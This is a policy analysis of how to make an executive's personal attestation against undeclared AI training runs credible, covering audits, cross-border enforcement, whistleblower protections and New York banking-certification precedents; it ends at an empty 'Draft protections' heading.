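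The auditors must not depend on the people they audit, including the compute chief. An internal auditor who reports to the chief would have to tell their own boss that the attestation needs another exception. A privacy settlement between the FTC and Facebook offers a partial solution. An independent committee of the board must approve Facebook's compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the compliance officers must also certify compliance independently of each other.

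An outside firm has its own reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. In the two data-security orders, an FTC official has sole discretion to approve the assessor. The verifier of an AI agreement could have the same power, and could repeat two or three audits each quarter without telling the firm in advance which ones.

### Contractors

The chief's attestation covers rented computing, so some of the people the chief relies on work for other companies. A cloud provider's manager may sign a statement that no undeclared run took place on the rented machines, but the chief cannot order that manager to open a log or answer an auditor's questions.

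The developer has to obtain those rights before the work starts. Its contracts should require written answers, access to job logs and interviews with relevant staff, and should bind subcontractors too. The EU annex's supply-chain document is a good model because it shows the signer which companies are involved. If a provider refuses these terms, the chief should list the provider's machines as unverified.

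Private reviews will probably cover contractors less thoroughly. Baker and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, so sending them all to meet the verifier is impractical. The verifier could instead choose people who handle the developer's account, maintain its machines or prepare its bills.

### Fewer people who know

Interviews and private reviews become less effective as AI systems do more of the work, because fewer people know what was done. Suppose each person who knows about the August run has a 30% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 83% with five such people (1 − 0.7⁵), 51% with two, and 30% with only the team lead. The chance is lower if the people involved coordinate their stories.

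A run of 10^22 FLOP is small enough for one person and a few AI agents to carry out. The person responsible for an AI agent should sign the sub-certification that the agent started no undeclared runs, and should say which facts come only from the agent's records. The agent's own statement should not count as a sub-certification, since nobody could hold the agent to account for it.

Audits will have to rely more on records as fewer people have first-hand knowledge of training jobs. The developer could audit a team's logs every quarter if fewer than three people have such knowledge of its jobs. If half of the 60 teams eventually met that test, the developer would need to audit 30 before drawing any sample, though automated searches could do much of the tracing. Teams with more witnesses would still need audits, because someone has to question those witnesses.

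### Draft reliance clause

> The signer may rely on a statement by another person (a "sub-certifier") only if it is in writing, names its author, and identifies which facts the author knows first-hand. A statement that only repeats what others reported does not count, and neither does a statement by an AI system. The attestation must not rest primarily on sub-certifiers' statements. After the deadline for answers, the verifier must choose one-sixth of the sub-certifiers at random for audit. The auditors must choose at least another sixth based on risk, and must also audit the records of every team in which fewer than three people know its training jobs first-hand. For each statement, the auditors must (a) trace the reported runs to the job logs, (b) choose other jobs from the logs and look for them in the statement, (c) compare the logs with a record that the team cannot edit, and (d) interview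 the sub-certifier and, where possible, a colleague separately, without their managers or the developer's lawyers. If the auditors find a false statement, they must audit every sub-certifier under the same manager. If they find a second, they must audit all sub-certifiers. The signer must correct or list any statement that the auditors found false or could not confirm. The verifier must approve the auditors and may repeat any audit. Only an independent committee of the board may dismiss an internal auditor. The audit report must list the evidence examined, the hours worked and any disagreement with the signer. The developer must let employees chosen by the verifier privately compare its declarations with what they know. It must obtain the same audit and interview rights from contractors, and the signer must list any contractor that refuses. Meeting these conditions does not excuse a signer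 who ignored a specific sign that a statement was false.

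## Enforcing a false attestation across borders

Suppose the audits and the evidence file show that the compute chief knew about the August run and signed anyway. The draft wording calls this an offense, but a treaty binds states, so the chief faces a criminal penalty only if some country's law makes the false signature a crime. Contracts can also attach consequences to a false signature. For example, an employment contract could let the developer dismiss the chief, and a sales contract could let a chipmaker stop deliveries to the developer.

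### Four routes to a penalty

Each party to the agreement could make false attestation a crime under its own law, or make the developer's license depend on the attestation. The signer could also file the attestation with a foreign authority, or an international body could bar a dishonest signer from the role.

| Route | Who investigates | Who decides | What stops a government from shielding its own company |
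|---|---|---|---|
| Crime at home | Home police and prosecutors | Home courts | Very little, apart from pressure by other states |
| License condition | Home regulator | Home regulator, then home courts | Other states can withhold chips or approval for new runs |
| Foreign filing | Foreign authority | Foreign courts | The home government cannot drop the case, but can withhold the evidence and the signer |
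| International ban | The verifier | A panel or council of several states | The home government can be outvoted, and the verifier can reject the signer's future attestations |

Home prosecutors have the best access to evidence, since they can search the developer's offices and compel team 37 to testify. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on them. Its Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids. The convention has 193 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence. Some of those parties may not have working penal laws, however, because joining the treaty does not itself enact them. An AI agreement could encourage states to act quickly by prohibiting runs above 10^22 FLOP in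 a country until its law is in force. It should also make false attestation a separate crime, because Article VII covers forbidden activities, not lying in a signed statement.

A country can let more than one prosecutor decide whether to bring a case. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate developers of the most advanced models, would let state attorneys general sue for most of the civil penalties that the federal Attorney General could seek. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's lawsuit, so a federal government that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on.

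Licensing is faster, because a regulator can suspend a license without proving what the chief was thinking. The FRONTIER Act would forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement would contain little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, but a government could add the quarterly attestation to such a filing. The bill's emergency powers also suggest a timetable for suspensions. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend work on it for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. The secretary would have to decide a developer's challenge to the first order within 30 days. A false attestation wouldn't justify such an order by itself, so the agreement would need to make it a separate ground for suspension.

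Under a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). This would protect developers from a vindictive official. But even a training run of 10^24 FLOP may take little more than a day, so it might finish before the court ruled.

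Neither version helps if the home regulator doesn't want to act. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, an international agency would review every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it started, so the agency could still refuse new runs by any developer without a valid attestation. The draft treats 30 days of silence from the agency as approval unless the agency asks for more time, so an unresolved false attestation should pause the 30-day period.

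The FATCA certifications are a precedent for filing abroad. If the compute chief files the attestation with a foreign government, that country could prosecute a lie even if prosecutors at home do nothing. It may have to wait until the chief travels, since many countries do not extradite their own citizens. A larger problem is that foreign filing gives a rival government a pretext for arresting executives. An honest chief who had made a mistake might be afraid to travel there again, even to change planes. Foreign filing would therefore be a bad deal for signers unless an international panel, with no members from either country, first had to find that the attestation was knowingly false.

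A ban can be enforced without police, because the verifier stops accepting the chief's signature and the developer has to find another signer before its next large run. The developer may pick someone more obedient, though. Whether a ban is imposed would depend largely on who votes. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-member council that approves surprise inspections by majority, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no vetoes. If bans followed the same rule, a state would need seven other members to vote with it to protect its compute chief, although six absences would also block the vote by breaking the quorum. Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with only the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so each could protect its own developers.

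The best combination is probably to make a false attestation a crime in the signer's home country, backed by a ban and by the agency's power to refuse new runs. The ban and the refusals still work when the home government does nothing, and they give foreign police no new powers.

### Whether the government knows about the run

Making a false attestation a crime under domestic law works best when the company has also deceived its own government. That government is then accused of breaking a treaty because of something it didn't know about, so it has a reason to find the culprit. It can seize the job logs within days and offer the team lead leniency for testifying against the chief.

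A government may also suspect a violation and prefer not to look, perhaps because the August run produced a model that its army would like to use. This is deliberate ignorance, like the compute chief's, and the best answer is again to require an inquiry. When the verifier sends it specific evidence, the government should have to investigate and, by a fixed date, either bring charges or explain in writing why it won't.

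If the government ordered the run, its criminal law may work against the honest signer. Its prosecutors are supposed to punish false attestations, but they would leave alone a chief who signs falsely and could charge one who refuses with revealing secrets. The chief who refuses could also lose their job. It would also be harsh for another country to punish someone who signed falsely to avoid prison at home. The agreement should excuse signers who acted under a serious threat and hold the state responsible for the breach.

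A personal attestation does little to deter such a government, but it forces the government to coerce one more person, who may talk later. The agreement could also require a minister to sign a statement that no government body had ordered, carried out or concealed an undeclared run. A minister who was part of the plan would sign, but a minister might start asking questions if the intelligence services had hidden the run from them.

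### What protects a signer who tells the truth

Scher and colleagues want whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and forbidden research. Their overview of the agreement's main components lists sanctions and visa bans as ways to pressure other countries, but it lists no protection for whistleblowers. A visa ban on a whole country could even hinder whistleblowing, because it would trap an engineer who wanted to leave and report a violation. Any such ban should exempt people with evidence of a violation.

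LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company. If no American law prohibited undeclared runs, reporting one might fall outside that protection. Making false attestation a crime would therefore also help protect engineers who expose it.

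Reporting to an international verifier is riskier. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to an international inspector, so a developer could probably sue an engineer who gave an inspector the August job log.

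Employment contracts can also silence people. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees accept broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the terms, but LawAI notes that the law that allowed this pressure has not changed. The agreement should make such terms unenforceable against anyone who talks to the verifier.

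The compute chief needs protection for refusing to sign as well as for reporting. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, proposes extending an AI whistleblower bill to cover people who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. Once false attestation was a federal crime, the extension would protect a chief who refused a boss's order to sign falsely.

All of this assumes the courts will side with the signer against an employer. If the government itself ordered the run, the signer needs help from outside the country.

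Asylum is the obvious thing to offer a signer who discloses a violation. An international body has no territory, so member states would have to promise in advance to admit the signer and close family. A government that expected this could take away the signer's passport or keep the family at home. It would also complain that a rival was acquiring its trade secrets, which would be a reasonable complaint if, for example, a Chinese compute chief moved to California. A third country could host the signer instead, with the verifier's own staff asking the questions. Because asylum may tempt people to invent violations, the verifier should check the signer's account against the job logs before accusing anyone.

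A confidential refusal would let the chief stay at home. The verifier could give each signer two codes, one for a free signature and one for a forced signature, that look the same to everybody else. A forced attestation would then arrive on time without revealing the warning. But the verifier would have to act on the warning without exposing the chief. Suppose it inspects 10% of developers at random each quarter and always inspects after a warning, and the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the chief has sent one. An inspection would raise the government's estimate to about 34%. If the verifier inspected half of all developers at random, the estimate would rise to only about 10%. Many states would also regard the codes as espionage, and a government could demand both codes from the chief in advance.

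Requiring notice when a signer is suddenly replaced is less dramatic and easier to negotiate. A government or developer that expects its compute chief to refuse to sign may appoint a new one shortly before the signing date. Suppose that 2% of compliant developers and 30% of violating ones replace their signer in the three weeks before an attestation is due. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 900 compliant and 100 violating, there would be 18 replacements at compliant developers and 30 at violating ones, so about 62% of sudden replacements would be at violating developers. The numbers are invented, and the 30% assumes that many signers at violating developers know enough to object. Even so, a sudden replacement would justify a private interview with the former chief, though not a presumption of violation.

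If states will accept only one of the three measures, it should be the notice, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't require the former chief to act first.

### State secrets and government laboratories

A government could classify the August run and forbid the chief to mention it. The chief could then neither list the run nor truthfully leave it out. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it decided that a run broke the treaty. Classified runs could be declared under the same confidentiality rule, with inspectors reading the technical details on site.

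The signer must at least be free to tell the verifier that a run took place, when it happened and how large it was. Otherwise, a state could hide any violation by classifying it. If a state forbids even this disclosure, the signer should be able to write "I cannot complete this statement" without giving a reason, and the verifier should hold the state responsible for the missing information.

False attestations are harder to punish at government-run laboratories because the same state employs the signer, issues any license and directs the prosecutors. Foreign courts also usually give officials immunity for their official acts. That leaves the ban, inspections and pressure from other states.

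The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." Americans may accept that in a domestic law, but China would hardly accept it in an agreement meant to rule out secret American projects. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids the problem by forbidding states to conduct large runs as well as to permit them. The head of a government laboratory should sign the same attestation as the compute chief, and the verifier should inspect that laboratory more often because the signature provides less assurance.

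### The same offense in different legal systems

Even governments acting in good faith may punish different conduct if the agreement uses words like "knowingly" or "recklessly" and leaves each country to interpret them. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial risk. German courts have no exact equivalent. They ask whether someone who foresaw a possible result also accepted it. If so, they treat the result as intended. A compute chief who heard the director's remark, worried about it and hoped for the best might be guilty under the American test but not under the German one.

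The draft offenses partly avoid this by describing what the signer did. "Skipped a required inquiry without listing it" should mean much the same in English, German and Chinese, and so should "noticed a specific sign of an undeclared run and neither explained nor listed it". Before the agreement takes effect, judges from each country could decide the same 20 invented cases, and the drafters could then fix the wording that led to disagreements.

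### What the American federal bills require

The FRONTIER Act does not require a developer's officers to certify anything. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six House sponsors, three from each party, and says the bill was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

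Under the FRONTIER Act, the people who sign come from outside the developer, and the executive in charge of the chips signs nothing. A lead auditor certifies the results of a yearly audit of each large developer. The very largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organization, whose lead partner certifies at least every six months that its report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". That certification is not limited to what the partner knows.

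The bill's rules on false statements apply to companies, and they differ by document. In the report that accompanies a new model, a developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, which seems to leave a loophole for managers who never asked whether the statement was accurate. For the developer's reply to an outside assessment, the bill penalizes any material misrepresentation or omission and doesn't use the word "knowingly". Prison is possible only for people who willfully violate an emergency order or willfully get others to do so.

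The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill's limits on state law are aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill displaced California's rule on false statements, American law could become more lenient toward developers that never checked. The bill also contains no protection against retaliation. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, 10,000 times the 10^22 FLOP in the compute chief's statement.

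Anthropic's draft appears to be no better as a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes it as a bill on frontier AI safety and security. Hashim reports that outside evaluators would certify themselves, with no license, and mentions no certification by a company officer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a defense of the bill by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which doesn't mention officer certification either, though Cimino does say that states could still pass whistleblower laws.

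The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, includes its own whistleblower protections. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, also list reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and civil penalties among its main features, but they do not list certification by an officer.

Congress could add a personal attestation to the FRONTIER Act without much redesign, because the yearly audit already has to assess whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough power. One of those people could sign the attestation.

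### Draft implementation duty

> No developer or government body in a party's jurisdiction may start a training run above 10^22 FLOP until that party has passed laws that (a) criminalize the signer's offenses under this agreement, as the agreement describes them, on its territory and for its citizens abroad; (b) bar a developer from starting such runs while it has no valid attestation; (c) forbid anyone to punish, dismiss or sue a person for refusing to sign a statement they believe is incorrect, or for giving the verifier, in good faith, evidence of a violation; and (d) override any contract or secrecy rule that would stop a person from telling the verifier that a run took place, when, and how large it was. These laws must also cover government laboratories. When the verifier sends a party specific evidence of a false attestation, the party must investigate and, within 90 days, either charge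 the signer or give the verifier its reasons for not doing so. A panel with no members from that party must review those reasons. If the party misses the deadline or the panel rejects its reasons, the verifier may treat this as a breach by the party. After hearing the signer, the panel may bar a signer who committed an offense from signing again. No other party may prosecute the signer unless the panel has found that the signer knew the attestation was incorrect. A signer who acted under a serious threat commits no offense, and the party responsible for the threat is liable for the breach. A developer that replaces its signer must notify the verifier within two days and let it interview the former signer in private. Each party's minister responsible for AI must attest every year that no government body ordered, carried out or concealed an undeclared run. Parties must admit any signer who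 faces punishment for disclosing a violation, together with close family, and must exempt them from visa bans.

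## Keeping honest people willing to sign

A compute chief who signs could now face prosecution, a ban and years of legal bills. Those threats are aimed at people who lie or avoid asking, but they may also deter careful people from signing.

Such refusals make attestations less informative. In the earlier example with required inquiries, signers at 810 of 900 compliant developers and 30 of 100 violating ones signed, so the odds that a developer with a signed attestation was complying were 27 to 1. Suppose fear of wrongful punishment makes half of those 810 refuse but has no effect at the violating developers. The odds fall to 13.5 to 1. A refusal also becomes weaker evidence of a violation, because refusals at compliant developers rise from 90 to 495 while those at violating developers stay at 70.

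### New York's 2015 proposal for banks

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which regulates banks and insurers, has tried to solve this problem twice. In February 2015 its head, Benjamin Lawsky, suggested that senior executives personally attest to their banks' systems for catching money laundering. That December the department proposed Part 504, a rule that would require each bank to have one program to look for suspicious transactions after they happened and another to block payments that break sanctions.

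NYDFS's proposal, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, called for the chief compliance officer to certify every year that the programs met all the requirements. The officer would sign "to the best of their knowledge", but anyone who filed an "incorrect or false" certification might face criminal penalties, so even an officer who signed sincerely could be at risk. Under Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, the statement is unqualified and the penalty depends on knowledge.

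### The company lawyers' objections

The most detailed objection was the Association of Corporate Counsel's March 2016 letter, *Proposed Addition of Part 504 to Title 3 NYCRR*, which 74 compliance officers and general counsel also signed. It made three main arguments.

The first was that an officer who had checked diligently could be prosecuted for a mistake that nobody at the bank could have found, such as a vendor's software misclassifying some transactions. The association said this demanded "omniscience". The compute chief would be in the same position if a team lead lied and doctored the job log.

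The association also argued that compliance officers often lack the authority to fix the problems they find. A chief executive can move money and staff, but a compliance officer may recommend a repair and be turned down. Capable people might then avoid the banks with weak systems, which need them most.

Finally, the proposal did not specify what knowledge or intent would make an officer criminally liable. The association suggested using section 672 of the state's Banking Law, which punishes false entries made with intent to deceive, or at least requiring knowledge or recklessness.

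Some of these requests would have helped careless signers as much as careful ones. An intent test would excuse an officer who never looks at the system, since that officer may not intend to deceive. The association also wanted officers to certify only that the programs were appropriately designed, which would be true even if somebody had switched them off.

### What the final rule changed

NYDFS adopted the final rule on June 30, 2016, without first publishing a revised draft for comment.

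| Part of the rule | 2015 proposal | 2016 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Chief compliance officer or equivalent | Every board member, or one or more senior officers |
| Review | The signer reviewed the programs or had someone review them | The signer reviewed documents, reports and opinions "as necessary" |
| Inquiry | No separate statement | The signer took "all steps necessary to confirm" that the program complies |
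| Compliance | The program meets all requirements, to the best of the signer's knowledge | The same, with the same qualifier |
| Penalties | Possible criminal penalties for an "incorrect or false" filing | Enforcement under "any applicable laws" |
| Weaknesses | No changing the program to avoid reporting suspicious activity or because staff cannot review the alerts | The bank must document weaknesses and its work to fix them |
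| Records | No specific period | Five years |

The association got the criminal-penalty sentence removed. It also made some progress on authority, since people who control budgets can now sign. But Locke Lord's *Final New York Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Released* (2016) argued that the department had merely shifted the burden from compliance officers to boards and senior managers.

For hidden faults, the rule kept the knowledge qualifier, but the signer must also claim, without qualification, to have taken "all steps necessary". An officer who asked nobody could not truthfully claim that. Unfortunately, even an officer who asked a great many people couldn't be sure the claim was true, because the rule, unlike the compute chief's inquiry clause, doesn't list the steps.

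The final rule also softened the standard for banks by requiring programs "reasonably designed" for their purpose. Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Requires Board or Senior Officers to Certify AML and Sanctions Compliance* (2016) described a risk in this change too, because a bank could have every feature on the department's list and still be told in hindsight that its program was not reasonably designed.

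### Whether signers could still be prosecuted

The ABA Banking Journal reported that the final rule had removed the certification "with personal liability for non-compliance". Law firms still saw risks for signers. Locke Lord noted that New York's penal law separately punishes anyone who files a document containing false information with a public office. Crowell & Moring thought that section 672 presumably still applied, although deleting the words "incorrect or false" gave some comfort to people who made innocent mistakes. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) noted that NYDFS could still refer cases to the state attorney general for criminal enforcement.

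An AI agreement would face the same problem, since most countries already have general laws against false statements to officials. If the agreement promised only that diligent signers commit no offense "under this agreement", they could still be prosecuted under those laws, so the protection has to cover those laws too.

### Signing when something is already wrong

A bank might find a fault in March and need until June to fix it, but the certification is due on April 15. Crowell & Moring warned that such a bank could be punished for not certifying and its signer for certifying falsely. NYDFS answered in October 2017 that a bank that was not fully compliant could not submit the certification. Its guidance, reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017), offered no other form for admitting the fault and described the certification as a stand-alone document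 that needed no explanatory material.

A rule like this encourages signers to decide that a known weakness doesn't count. In August 2022, the trading company Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million for various failures. According to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*, this was apparently the first public case in which NYDFS cited a violation of Part 504. The department called the company's certification for 2019 "improper", noting that the head of anti-money laundering at a sister company had acknowledged that Robinhood Crypto did not comply. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine* describes how the chief compliance officer had filed the certification anyway.

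The case also supports the association's point about authority. The compliance officer reported to the director of product operations, and the company had little influence over the staff and money that its parent provided for compliance.

### Part 500 and the option to admit noncompliance

NYDFS did better with Part 500, its cybersecurity rule for financial companies. At first, the board or a senior officer certified compliance to the best of their knowledge, on a similar form. In 2023 NYDFS gave companies a choice, which ended what JD Supra called a "bedeviling catch-22".

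Under NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a company may certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year. Otherwise, it must file an acknowledgment that lists every section it did not materially comply with, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are finished. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign either form. The rule describes the certification without a knowledge qualifier, but requires the company to have documents sufficient to "accurately determine and demonstrate" its compliance and to keep them for five years.

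The acknowledgment is worth copying because the same people sign on the same date whether the news is good or bad. A chief executive can't leave bad news for somebody junior to sign.

The word "materially" suits an AI agreement less well. According to JD Supra, NYDFS says that a company that has violated its cybersecurity rule may still be able to certify material compliance. That makes sense for a long rule under which a single failure to meet an obligation is a violation. The compute chief's statement already excludes small runs by setting a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so "materially" would only invite lawyers to argue that a run of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP was unimportant.

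### Penalties for improper certifications

NYDFS's enforcement of Part 500 shows how a company can be fined over a mistake. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities Take Your Annual Certifications Seriously* describes the insurer First Unum, which had introduced multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, but had misconfigured it so that more internet addresses could bypass the check than the company intended. First Unum certified compliance, and NYDFS fined it and an affiliate $1.8 million after two security incidents. Linklaters conceded that the configuration mistake did not sound unreasonable, but concluded that the department would not tolerate a certification it regarded as false.

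Healthplex, a dental insurance company, paid a $2 million penalty in 2025. The National Law Review reports that it had certified compliance for 2018 through 2021 even though it lacked the extra login check for outside access to its network. It also took more than four months to report an intrusion it should have reported within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, an article about $19 million in fines on auto insurers, lists improper certifications among the failings that often lead to such penalties.

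The companies paid in all these cases, mostly for several failings at once, so the amounts don't show how much was for the incorrect certification. But Cooley warns that the person who certifies could be personally liable for false statements. A signer reading about First Unum would reasonably wonder whether the next configuration mistake might be treated as a lie on their part.

### Do people actually leave?

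In its letter, the association predicted that criminal penalties would deter the people best able to run compliance programs, and the American Bankers Association made the same argument. Both groups were voicing a worry, and both wanted a milder rule. The 74 signatures do not show that anybody resigned.

In 2013, India made independent directors, who sit on boards but do not manage the company, personally liable for wrongdoing that happened with their knowledge and consent, or where they "had not acted diligently". In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021) studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange from April 2009 to March 2016. Annual turnover of independent directors rose from 10.2% to 13.9% after the reform. Turnover among inside directors, whom the reform did not affect, did not increase significantly.

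The liability made experts more likely to leave, but it also drove out some directors who often missed meetings, and the directors who stayed attended more regularly. Investors still seem to have judged the change harmful overall, because share-price reactions to the replacements implied a 1.16% fall in company value.

India introduced other governance reforms at around the same time, but Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen tested these and concluded that they did not explain the departures. The Indian setting was unusually harsh. Courts froze directors' personal assets, the law barred companies from indemnifying directors for wrongdoing, and regulation capped directors' pay, so companies could do little to compensate them for the risk.

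American companies were better able to pay. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) studied more than 8,000 public companies. Director turnover rose substantially after the 2002 act, especially on audit committees, but boards grew larger. Median pay per director rose by more than $38,000 (over 50%) between 2001 and 2004, while chief executives' pay rose by 24%. In a small sample of companies that disclosed the figures, median premiums for directors' liability insurance rose by more than 150%. Some of the extra pay was for extra work, since audit committees met more than twice as often.

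The seats were filled, but partly by less experienced people. *The Impact of Governance Reform on Board Functioning* cites a 2012 study by Chen and Moers, which found that newcomers largely made up the shortage of independent directors. Similarly, a developer might quickly find a new compute chief who didn't know which engineers to ask.

Two other studies reach different conclusions about how the risk of lawsuits affects the quality of directors. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, 2020) examines a 1999 appeals court ruling that made securities class actions harder to bring. Afterward, the quality of newly recruited directors improved, but only among people who had not previously been exposed to such lawsuits, and there was little sign that protection helped companies keep good directors. By contrast, *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director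 Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a Delaware ruling that increased the risk of lawsuits. Affected companies added better-qualified members to the committees that set pay, perhaps to avoid being sued.

None of these studies covers people who sign compliance statements, and a director can usually give up a board seat more easily than a compute chief can give up a career, so predicting mass refusals from this evidence would go too far.

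 The likelier effect is that somebody always signs, but at a higher price and with less experience.

### What a careful signer would need to be paid

The higher the risk of wrongful punishment, the more extra pay an honest signer needs. Suppose the signer values the damage from such punishment, including lost earnings, legal bills and perhaps prison, at $10 million. If the chance of this is 0.5% a year, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the signer needs at least that much extra pay. At 5%, the figure is $500,000. Most people would want more, because they dislike a small chance of ruin even when the pay covers the average loss.

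Honest people's willingness to sign depends on how likely they think they are to be punished. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found that outside directors had rarely paid anything out of their own pockets for failing to do their jobs, yet the risk still worries people. A verifier could cheaply reduce unfounded fear by publishing how many signers it investigated, cleared and punished each year.

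Reckless people may accept the job more readily because they think less about the risk or assume they can talk their way out of trouble. They also skip the work of checking. Suppose a developer offers an extra $200,000 to 100 candidates, of whom 80 are careful and 20 are reckless. If the careful candidates put the risk at 5%, perhaps 8 of them accept, along with 18 of the reckless ones, so 69% of those who accept are reckless. If the careful candidates put the risk at 0.5%, perhaps 72 of them accept, along with the same 18 reckless ones, and the reckless share falls to 20%.

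Higher pay would attract careful people to the job, but it would attract everyone else too. Reducing the chance of wrongful punishment is better because it mainly benefits people who do the work carefully.

### Testing the protections

A good protection should lower the expected loss of a careful signer but not of one who hides a run. The table starts with a careful signer who faces a 5% chance of wrongful punishment and a dishonest signer who faces a 30% chance of deserved punishment. All the figures are invented.

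| Protection | Careful signer's expected loss | Dishonest signer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Completing the required steps cuts the chance of wrongful punishment to 0.5% | $50,000 | $3 million |
| The penalty scale limits the loss from an honest mistake to $1 million | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Somebody else pays $2 million of legal costs, whatever the verdict | $400,000 | $2.4 million |
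| Anyone may correct a statement without penalty, even after the verifier finds the run | $0 | $0 |

Protecting signers who completed the required steps cuts a careful signer's expected loss by 90% without helping a dishonest one, provided that the protection covers only signers who also followed up warning signs. Without that condition, a compute chief could send 60 questions, ignore a worrying reply and still be protected. In 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NYDFS for express protection for companies that certified and showed that they conformed to Part 500. The final rule makes good faith only one factor in setting a penalty, so an honest signer has little certainty in advance.

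A signer who can list a doubt as an exception doesn't have to choose between lying and refusing to sign. FATCA's qualified certifications and Part 500's acknowledgments both work this way. But a signer could repeat an exception such as "I could not verify our rented computing" every quarter until nobody reads it. Each exception should therefore name a job, site or person and give a date for resolving the doubt. If the same exception appears twice, the verifier should inspect.

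**Correction periods.** As the last row of the table shows, a generous correction rule can defeat the purpose of the attestation, because a signer could lie, wait to see whether anybody noticed, and correct the statement only if caught. Corrections should protect signers only from the consequences of what they did not know when they signed. The rule should forgive an error like First Unum's configuration mistake if the company reports it promptly.

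When setting a penalty, the New York Department of Financial Services must consider at least 15 listed factors, including whether the violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate. That is sensible for companies, but a signer can't work out the likely penalty from such a list. Graded penalties with a fixed limit for each offense would be clearer.

But a low limit creates a loophole. Suppose skipping a question carries a $100,000 fine and investigators notice only 30% of the time. The expected cost is $30,000, which a compute chief with a $1 million bonus at stake might pay to avoid an awkward answer. Fines should therefore rise with the signer's pay. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) similarly compares a company's fine with its revenue, and estimates that the $250,000 was at least 3.3% of a small money transmitter's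 revenue. The verifier should also check evidence files routinely, because a missing question is visible there even if nobody has discovered a run.

The draft also needs to limit the penalty for overlooking a line in the search results, because it treats the chief as having noticed every one. If each of 200 lines contained a problem, a reader who catches 99.9% of problems would still miss at least one about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999^200). Few lines will contain a problem, so the real risk is much smaller, but prison would be a disproportionate penalty for an honest chief who missed a line out of fatigue. If the file shows that the chief read the results, an overlooked line should lead to a fine at most.

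**Paid legal defense.** A legal defense can be expensive even for someone who is cleared. The association's letter cites Lauren Stevens, a drug company's lawyer whom prosecutors indicted twice over her answers to an informal Food and Drug Administration inquiry. A judge threw out the case and said it should never have been brought. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) points out that even insured directors may want to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit.

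If the developer pays, however, it may choose a lawyer who protects the company even when that hurts the signer. It would be safer for all developers to pay into a shared fund and for the signer to choose the lawyer. The fund should cover legal fees but never fines, and a signer convicted of knowingly lying should repay it. That would restore the dishonest signer's expected loss in the table to $3 million.

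**Authority to stop work** protects signers without reopening the loophole for ignorance. A compute chief who can suspend a suspicious job has less reason to fear being blamed for somebody else's decision, and less excuse for doing nothing. The developer may lose a few days of work on a permitted run, but a time limit on suspensions and a quick appeal to the board would keep that loss tolerable.

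If negotiators accept only two of these measures, they should choose protection for signers who complete the required steps and authority for signers to stop work. The first removes most of the risk to careful people, and the second addresses the complaint that signers are held responsible for things they cannot control.

### Draft protections

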